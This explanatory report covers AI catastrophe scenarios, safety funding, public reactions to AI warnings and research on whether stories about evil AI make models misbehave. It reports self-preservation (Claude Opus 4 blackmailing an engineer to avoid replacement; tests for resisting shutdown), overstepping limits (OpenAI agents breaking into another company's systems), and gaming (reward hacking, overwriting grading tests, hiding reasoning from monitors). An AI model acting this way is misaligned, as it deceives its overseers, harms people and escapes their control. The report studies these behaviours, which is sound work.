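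*AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were the two best-known AI doom scenarios of 2025. *AI 2027*, published in April by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, describes month by month how an imaginary company uses AI to automate its own research while racing a Chinese rival. In one ending the company slows down in time, and in the other its AI kills nearly everyone. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September, argues that any superhuman AI built with methods like today's would wipe out humanity, and it calls for an international ban.

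Both works describe machines that end up with goals nobody chose, which is how Yudkowsky had always read the maximizer, but neither relies on the paperclip example. *AI 2027* also gives a detailed account of companies and governments under pressure. A government could monitor the route to disaster it describes by asking how much of a company's research AI is doing.

Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI got out of control, Vance worried that China would carry on. Altman had reasoned the same way about Google ten years earlier. Besides making readers want to stop, a frightening scenario can make them want to win, especially if they doubt that anyone else will stop.

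Research on controlling AI continued after the renaming, now described as "security". Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for people seeking grants, lists the British institute's Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million. The American centre is helping two other federal agencies to run AI Forge, which pays universities to study how to interpret and control AI. The British government said its institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. So the people who lost support in Britain were mainly those who studied present harms, although the politicians had insulted the doomers.

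California tried again in September 2025, when Newsom signed a narrower law that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The law includes a model escaping its developer's control as one possible cause of catastrophe.

### What the companies say they are afraid of

The leading companies were already publishing such documents before California required them. Each document lists abilities that would make a model too dangerous to use or release without stronger protection. The table compares the frameworks that three companies published in 2025.

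| Threat | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Under study | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large-scale manipulation of people | No | No | Yes |
| Resisting or escaping human control | Under study | Considered under AI research | Under study |

The paperclip maximizer had little influence on concern about AI-assisted weapons. Governments worried about chemical and biological weapons long before AI could help anyone make them, and AI companies now base their precautions on test results. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out, from its tests, that the model would give useful help to someone trying to make such weapons.

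The concern about AI research dates to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than people could design still cleverer machines. Bostrom and *AI 2027* both build on that argument. AI companies now test for this ability by measuring how well models do the work of the companies' own engineers.

The last row comes closest to the paperclip machine. OpenAI said the dangers it was studying included a model that could survive on its own, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, which is roughly Omohundro's list of drives. Google DeepMind described models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down, which closely matches what Soares and colleagues meant by an AI that is not corrigible. Here the scenario came first and shaped the tests. Before GPT-4's release in 2023, outside testers checked whether it could copy itself and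 gather resources without help, and found that it could not.

In these frameworks, scenarios mostly influenced which abilities the companies look for, and test results determine when they have to act. None of the three companies set a separate threshold for reward hacking, the failure that researchers have since documented most thoroughly. Companies had seen many small examples by 2025, but each looked more like a nuisance than a catastrophe.

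### Bans and worried employees

In July 2026 a group of AI agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's systems to get the answers to a test. Two months later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the bill would make criminals of people who build today's AI. That month Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress. Neither ban has become law.

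The bill would outlaw the machine itself, as Yudkowsky and Soares had asked a year earlier. Its timing also fits a reaction to the break-in or to how fast AI was improving, and supporters of a ban may well have had all of these in mind. Such a bill would have been hard to imagine in early 2025, so something changed after Vance's speech, though the book alone is unlikely to have caused the change.

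Many people inside the companies were also frightened by then. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. These models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

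The employees based their reasons on things they had seen. Models trained by trial and error had got better at gaming their rewards, even bypassing safety measures for a higher score. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story for the people monitoring them. Unreleased models had caused some of the industry's worst incidents. One researcher went further and predicted that machines smarter than people would be able to trick them, which is still hypothetical but now builds on observed behaviour.

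Mills's sources are anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the companies did not dismiss the fears. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Altman, who in 2015 had thought nobody could stop AI, was now promoting his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on its development.

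An Anthropic mathematician also used one of the same unreleased models to prove the Riemann hypothesis that November. Bostrom had imagined an AI converting the Solar System into hardware for the same purpose.

### Where the money comes from now

Safety funding has grown faster in 2026 than in any other year with comparable figures. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts funding for technical safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion or more in 2026. The table uses Manifund's broader estimates, updated on 1 November, which cover donors with money to spend on AI safety.

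| Donor | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not known | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funds | $32 million | $138 million |
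| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million |

The totals count some money twice, because the larger donors also give to the smaller ones. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its safety grants by November, and Longview has taken down the page that gave its target. Even if the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing and Longview only repeated its 2025 figure, the total would be about two and a half times the previous year's. The totals exclude what companies spend on their own safety teams.

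Coefficient Giving explains the increase without citing a catastrophe scenario. The head of its AI programme now expects transformative AI sooner because of rapid progress, AI that writes software, AI companies' extraordinary revenue growth and daily experience of using the models. Coefficient Giving also wants safety groups to be ready for new donors. According to Smith, one estimate put the new charitable wealth from Anthropic's and OpenAI's stock market listings at $370 billion, enough for about $40 billion of giving a year. That estimate covers every kind of charity, so AI safety would get only part of the money.

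But the scenarios help explain why a donor like this was already in place. Berger recalls that caring about AI risk seemed "really weird" ten years ago, and that his organisation did so because even a low probability of such a large effect justified the attention. In 2015 there were hardly any incidents to support that case. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory that Coefficient Giving helped to start, was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse the 2026 break-in. Berger says such expertise would clearly not exist without philanthropy. He is defending his own record, but it is hard to see who else would have paid for it.

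If nobody had written about superintelligence, ChatGPT and the incidents that followed would probably still have produced a field of AI safety. It would have started later, though nobody knows how much later, and with fewer trained people. It might also have paid more attention to misuse and less to machines that resist control.

The new money has also made donors more sensitive about how people talk about AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Tallinn and now Moskovitz. The organisation that runs it says it does not want to recommend grants for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public discussion. FLI pays people who make videos and other media about AI, and in September its priority subjects included the loss of human control. Donors also disagree about taking money from the industry. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, while Astralis refuses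 money from the major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI companies but by default gives the shares to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds.

Little of the money goes to research that starts from the maximizer. The largest safety grant Coefficient Giving has ever made, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Another $68 million will help the research group Epoch AI track AI progress. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on the problem that Soares and colleagues described, awarded $132,000 in its first round, to eight of more than 100 applicants. It has also paid $75,000 in prizes for earlier work. At its 2026 rate, Coefficient Giving commits as much roughly every two hours as the fund has paid out in total. Other donors may pay for similar research under different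 names.

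## How do audiences react to vivid AI warnings?

Vivid warnings about AI tend to make people slightly more worried, and experiments have found no consistent sign that stories about extinction make them care less about present harms. But few of the people who think AI could end humanity treat it as a leading political issue. When Americans compared messages about six kinds of AI risk, the ones about extinction were the least effective at making them want to act. Almost all of this evidence comes from questions people answered soon after seeing a single message.

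### Do extinction stories distract people from present harms?

Critics who say that talk of doom distracts from present harms may mean that it diverts money and laws, or that it changes what ordinary readers worry about. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a humanities scholar described how readers' worries might shift. The scholar said that books like Bostrom's contain "wonderful stories" that make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this does not make it the greatest risk.

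*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim about readers in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*. Three groups each read five of these texts, about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, or how much each would matter.

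As one would expect, the catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms, such as bias and misinformation.

| Experiment | Participants | Capability (1 to 5) | Likelihood (1 to 10) | Impact (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | +0.18 | Not measured | Not measured |
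| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Not measured | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so they corrected for the chance that some would succeed by luck. After the correction, only the +0.18 effect is statistically significant, and it is the opposite of what distraction would produce. The −0.42 effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and did not reappear in June with a larger American sample. If the effect is real, it could mean that bias looks less serious to someone who has just read about extinction.

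These ratings don't show whether warnings about one danger draw money and lawmaking away from others. A participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a foundation cannot spend the same dollar on two dangers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, went further. After the results came out, he said he had been wrong and that he did not think campaigners and policymakers had been distracted either.

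One version of the argument about institutions is that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then made people more worried about extinction.

In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. asked 403 Americans in October 2025 about 16 concerns, from job losses to superintelligence. People who worried more about any one concern tended to worry more about each of the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. Some of this may come from participants who choose high numbers for everything, but the pattern doesn't fit the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among concerns.

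### One victim or many

A story seems more likely to increase concern if it is about a particular person. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment that Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis. Each of 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia read one short story about an AI risk, such as a deepfake, a harmful chatbot or the design of a chemical weapon. Half the stories followed a single victim, and the others described the same problem with statistics. Participants rated their concern about AI before and after reading.

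Every story increased concern. Stories about one person increased it more, but only by 0.06 points, so the choice of victim mattered much less than the write-up's title suggests. Participants also rated these stories as more vivid, which statistically accounted for the whole difference in concern. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the rest because Ward's team assigned the stories at random but could not assign how vivid people found them. Readers who were already alarmed may have rated a story as vivid for that reason.

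This approach is hard to apply to extinction, which would have billions of victims, none of whom exists yet. The paperclip maximizer is easy to picture, but the usual version has no named characters. It may still be possible to tell a personal story about a future disaster. The most compelling story in the experiment was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, and it was the only one not taken from a news report.

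Stories can also change which dangers people think of. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants listed possible harms from medical AI. Without a story, 79% of the harms they named fell into three categories: worse health, loss of a service and invasion of privacy. The researchers measured variety with Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more categories. Entropy was 2.3 without a story, 2.9 with one and 3.7 when participants also discussed the story interactively, equivalent to about 5, 8 and 13 equally common kinds of harm. Discussion added at least as much variety as reading did. These stories were meant to make people think of many harms, so a tale with a single ending, such as grey goo, might not have the same effect.

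### Newcomers and experts

A longer and more forceful warning can greatly change some people's estimates of the danger. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

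Of roughly 180 people who came, 89 answered the survey both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, although most people (54 of the 89) chose the same band both times. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

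| Previous familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, which is plausible because they were hearing much of the argument for the first time. The fall among experts reflects only two people's answers and may mean nothing. There was no comparison group, and people may feel some pressure to agree with an author after listening to him for an hour, even in an anonymous poll. The audience was also unusual: its median estimate before the talk was about 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, so it would be useful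 for someone with less at stake to repeat it.

Field gave AI experts one of four readings at random. Three were warnings: an excerpt from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic near future, and Bill Joy's essay from 2000. The fourth, included for comparison, was a *Wired* article about AI that mentioned neither superhuman systems nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to show that the readings had caused it. Participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. One complained that their reading contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

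Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each reading, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. His result is still compatible with the Harvard one, because people who work on AI have usually formed an opinion before they read an essay about it.

Field suspects that experts are often sceptical because they don't know the research. Among those who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15% agreed that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But the worry could have come first, since worried people have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one AI safety fellowship, which probably attracted worried people and then taught them the terms.

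### Why worried people may not act

Surveys find very different levels of public alarm about AI depending on the question. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters that summer, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely did not name it.

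These answers can be consistent because the questions measure different things. People can be concerned about a danger without thinking it likely, and they can agree that the world should make it a priority without giving anything up. In 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. But people who are asked to name two issues must leave out all the others, such as the cost of living. Experts also give answers that seem to conflict. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks were overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

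*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI warnings affect people's willingness to act, using 18 short messages on six themes. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each saw 15 sets of four messages and chose which message in each set would make them most likely, and which least likely, to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last.

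Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public to support AI regulation, and their co-authors work for Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They are choosing a campaign strategy, and they spend most of the paper arguing for the one the test supports. But they write that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see extinction come last in the test.

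The bigger limitation is that the test only ranks messages. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 12 people in 100 to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade 10. The extinction message would lose most comparisons even though it worked nearly as well. Without a group that saw no message, the test can't show whether a message persuaded people or put them off. Each theme also had only three messages, so the wording of one could affect the theme's score. One line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt "what's even real anymore" lowered the whole mental health score.

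Even the winning theme may not mobilise people. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and take more interest in things that relate to their own lives. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this applies to AI. Travis M.'s survey gives the third suggestion some indirect support, since 55% of respondents were highly concerned about AI's effect on society but only 35% about its effect on their own lives.

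The studies don't contradict one another. After reading a headline, a voter could become more afraid of extinction without worrying any less about deepfakes, and still vote based on rent and sign only the petition about children and chatbots. Hoes and Gilardi measured fear of extinction and worry about deepfakes, while Trippenbach and colleagues asked about something closer to the choice of petition.

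### Who gives the warning

The same warning can also succeed or fail depending on whether people trust its source. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they listen. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), describes two rounds, with separate groups of liberal and conservative men and women.

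The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, the details of the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face came out. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the break-in, and the script became much more persuasive. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified.

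The second script began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then described the break-in, moved on to future catastrophes and ended with proposals for regulation. Engagious recommends this order but does not report testing any other. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as dropping a claim that AI makes people dumber, so the break-in may not account for all of the improvement. The summary does not include scores or the number of participants.

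One change was that the second script admitted the danger sounded like Hollywood, and participants then brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Safety researchers have long worried about such comparisons. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warned that people might take the subject less seriously if it reminded them of entertaining fiction. Engagious, however, thought the films gave participants a familiar reference point. Perhaps the comparison does less damage when it accompanies a real incident.

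The political gap that Engagious found also appears in national polls. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026, the share was 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives. Distrust of the people giving the warnings could explain part of the gap, but so could Republican leaders' mockery of "doomers" during much of that period.

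### What research on fear appeals adds

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly about health. A fear appeal describes a danger and recommends a way to avoid it. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) combined 158 comparisons involving 19,736 people. On average, fear appeals moved intentions or behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.31 standard deviations, compared with a milder message or none. With this modest effect, a typical person who saw the frightening message would be further in the recommended direction than about 62% of those who did not.

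According to leading theories, fear works only if people believe that the recommended action is effective and that they can take it. Otherwise they deal with the fear instead of the danger, for instance by refusing to think about it. Bigsby and Albarracín found support for only half of this. The effect was 0.35 when the message included a statement that the action worked (a vaccine prevents tetanus, say) and 0.18 when it did not. Telling people that the action was easy, or that they could manage it, made no measurable difference. However, these comparisons are mostly between different studies, and only one study in the collection varied the two kinds of reassurance separately.

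The effect also depended on the subject, at 0.55 for cancer but only 0.06 for environmental problems. This may be because a person can benefit directly from getting screened for cancer but cannot stop climate change alone. Warnings about superintelligence are probably more like the environmental ones, because a reader cannot stop a company from training a model.

A warning about AI can still tell people what would help, even though the action has to be collective. Engagious's scripts proposed specific measures, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch". Participants supported these whether or not they feared a catastrophe, and conservatives preferred them to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that officials would enforce them properly. Some conservative men worried, like Vice President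 Vance, that nothing would bind China, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement. In the terms of fear-appeal research, both groups doubted that the recommended action would work, and a more frightening description of the danger would not have resolved that doubt.

### From answers to actions

Even in health research, few studies measure what people do after a warning. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 studies and found that frightening messages often improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of them measured whether people got vaccinated, and adding fear to its information about tetanus made no difference.

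The best evidence on how messages about AI affect behaviour comes from a study of US state legislators, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024). In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 legislators. Some received a story, such as the arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others received neutral expert information, or only a description of the think tank. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by who clicked on the links or signed up for a webinar. Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the think tank description, about as much as expert information did.

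Legislators did not know they were in an experiment when they decided whether to click, so their clicks are a better test of real interest than a survey. But a click is weak evidence of how a legislator would vote, and the stories were about wrongful arrest and competition with China, not extinction.

None of these experiments observed researchers choosing topics or donors choosing grants. An online survey with five headlines is a poor model of how the few early donors to AI safety decided.

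## Can stories about AI catastrophe make AI systems behave worse?

Writing about AI catastrophe can make a language model more likely to choose harmful actions, but most of the evidence comes from small models answering questions that closely resemble the writing. When OpenAI repeated the main experiment on a larger model, the effect mostly disappeared on questions that resembled the writing less. In the original experiment, examples of well-behaved AI changed the model far more than examples of dangerous AI did. Developers can therefore probably address the problem without anyone having to stop writing about the risks.

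Language models learn from text, including stories about machines that turn on people, so those stories might influence how the models behave. A frightening story about grey goo can affect funders, politicians and readers, but not how a nanoparticle behaves.

### From a story to an action

Writers and characters tend to keep the same values from one page to the next, so during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model predicts text better if it can infer what kind of speaker produced a passage. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) call a consistent set of traits and values a persona. They adopt the hypothesis that pretraining gives the model a large stock of personas, and that later training on conversations assembles the helpful assistant from parts of them.

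Pretraining text also describes AI systems, from HAL 9000 to the scheming models in safety research. When a prompt identifies a model as an AI, the model may predict what an AI in that text would do. If the model is running as an agent, its prediction becomes an action. Later training usually teaches it to behave better, but developers cannot cover every situation, and in an unfamiliar one the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining.

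The hypothesis that stories about AI catastrophe could make AI systems behave worse is known as self-fulfilling misalignment. Alexander Turner set it out in March 2025 and called for experiments (Turner, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*). He had warned people not to read too much into his own power-seeking theorems, and he was cautious about this idea too, describing it as still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

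### Testing the idea on small models

Anthropic had published an early test that January. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues generated two sets of documents about Claude, one describing it as prone to reward hacking and the other as always doing what users intended. Neither set contained examples of cheating. The researchers trained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that invited cheating, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications. Their largest model cheated in 4.7% of responses without the documents, 9.1% after training on the first set and 3.5% after training on the second. One of the other models showed no increase.

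Realistic further training removed the increase in the most serious cheating, such as overwriting the tests that graded the model's code. Some milder effects survived, including a tendency to agree with users' politics. Hu and colleagues also found that an effect could return after seeming to disappear. When they trained models in a way that rewarded cheating, those that had seen the pro-cheating documents reasoned about reward much more often. Such text might strengthen the reward-seeking that models can learn through reinforcement. But the pro-cheating set contained about 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) on a single theme, far more concentrated than ordinary web text.

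In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch so they could control what each one learned about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and trained on about 550 billion tokens. One version used ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out about 9% of the data, removing most discussion of AI and of menacing non-human minds. For two more, they added synthetic documents to the web text, about 1% of the total, in which an AI facing a serious choice behaves well in one set and badly in the other.

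They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with one harmful and one acceptable answer. One question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, was whether the model would make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the questions drawn from articles, but not in the questions drawn from a textbook. The table shows how often each version chose the harmful answer. The last column gives the results after further training on conversations, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

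| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The documents about bad AI did little damage here, where random guessing would score 50%, and they made no difference on the textbook questions. After further training, the model that had seen these documents did better than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has already seen plenty of it.

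Adding the bad documents only at the end of pretraining had a much larger effect. Harmful choices rose to 74% and were still at 43% after further training. Most stories about dangerous AI are scattered through web text, so ordinary pretraining is closer to the version that ended at 21%. However, developers often save higher-quality text for the end, and that text could include safety research.

The comparison with the filtered version is better evidence about ordinary web text. Removing most discussion of AI cut harmful choices by 14 percentage points before further training and by 6 points after it. But the filter also removed much harmless writing about AI, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of catastrophe stories.

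### Does the effect survive in larger models?

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI tested Tice and colleagues' documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one copy on about 340 million tokens about good AI, another on the same amount about bad AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. OpenAI left out safety training because it might have hidden differences between the copies.

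On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the original study. In more realistic chats, the copy trained on text about bad AI usually did about as well as the one trained on text about good AI, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

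OpenAI has no firm explanation but suggests that documents of either kind may make the subject of misbehaviour more prominent, so that the model later learns good behaviour faster. If so, warnings about AI could be useful training material. But OpenAI tested only one type of document, added after pretraining, and stories included from the start of training might have a more lasting effect.

The result might also change for much more capable models. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, is concerned about models that come to classify themselves as superhuman AI. Pretraining appears to give models a far more negative picture of superhuman AI than of today's assistants.

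### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail?

Anthropic has publicly blamed stories for one kind of bad behaviour, blackmail. In 2025 it tested models in fictional scenarios where an AI faced replacement and had compromising information about an engineer, such as evidence of an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. Euronews (2026) quoted the company's view that the behaviour originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil". Futurism's *Blame Game* accused Anthropic of making a villain of the internet at large.

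In their technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) place much of the responsibility on Anthropic itself. They explain that Claude's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, with no examples of a model using tools. They think Claude therefore treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. They consider science fiction the most likely source of that expectation.

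Two results support them. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the Claude character. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on stories about well-behaved AIs, without writing the stories to match the tests, and it misbehaved less.

However, good examples could reduce blackmail whatever its cause, and Anthropic did not report training a version of Claude without science fiction. The models' written reasoning also fits instrumental convergence. One model wrote that being decommissioned would stop it from serving the goal in its instructions, so it had to prevent the decommissioning. A model could reach that conclusion from the goal alone, without any story about a murderous computer. The effect of changing the name is harder to explain that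 way, so stories may well have contributed, but the evidence does not show that they were the main cause.

### Filters, good examples and later training

People can still read whatever developers filter out of the training data. Filtering also had little effect on general ability in Tice and colleagues' experiment, where the average score on seven standard tests fell from 49% to 48%. But it reduced harmful choices much less than adding good examples did.

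A filter for stories about evil AI would also miss bad examples set by people. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, someone insults the adviser, who then gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. When the training set contained no such stories, the figure for rude users was 0.9%. The model also picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled a helpful assistant. If the same is true of fictional machines, stories about a courteous one, such as HAL 9000, may be a worse influence than stories about an openly hostile one, such as the Terminator.

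Some good examples work better than others. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but it helped much less than documents that directly described an AI making high-stakes choices. They suggest that novels spend too many words on plot and scenery, or that the direct documents worked better because they resembled the test. Anthropic had more success with fiction. It used stories that explained why the AI acted as it did, along with documents about Claude's constitution, a written statement of Claude's intended values. Together, these cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that documents like those about the constitution can lead two models to adopt different values from identical later training.

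Researchers disagree about when to add the examples. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding them at the end worked about as well as including them throughout. After further training, the models made harmful choices 9% of the time either way. Minder and colleagues inserted short moral comments, written in the assistant's voice, into about a tenth of the documents. A 3-billion-parameter model made better choices in dilemmas about AI risk if the comments appeared from the start, but not if they appeared only near the end. Late comments were enough, though, to make it resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

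Later training can also undo what a model learned from documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a shipping business in which an AI assigns crews either by a fairness charter or by price. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples to favour the cheapest crew over the fair one, the rate fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

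This is a problem for anyone relying on uplifting stories, but it also suggests that later training could override what a model learns from frightening ones. In the reverse experiment, a model trained to prefer profit made the profitable choice 92% of the time, which fell to 46% after a similarly small change.

Anthropic's results suggest that later training works best when it teaches reasons. Training Claude on examples in which an AI turned down temptations like those in its tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding explanations of the AI's values reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma reduced it to about 1%. No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's test. OpenAI has also reported broad improvements from reinforcement learning that rewards beneficial traits in realistic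 situations (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, 2026).

Training still has to reward the right behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating.

### Should people keep their warnings private?

A week after Anthropic published its reward-hacking experiment, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Consider keeping your threat models private*, argued that publishing descriptions of AI threats could make AI more likely to carry them out. But one writer's silence would hardly change a training set of hundreds of billions of words that already includes such stories. Developers are much better placed than writers to limit a story's influence, because they choose the training data and can filter the story out or outweigh it with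 better examples.

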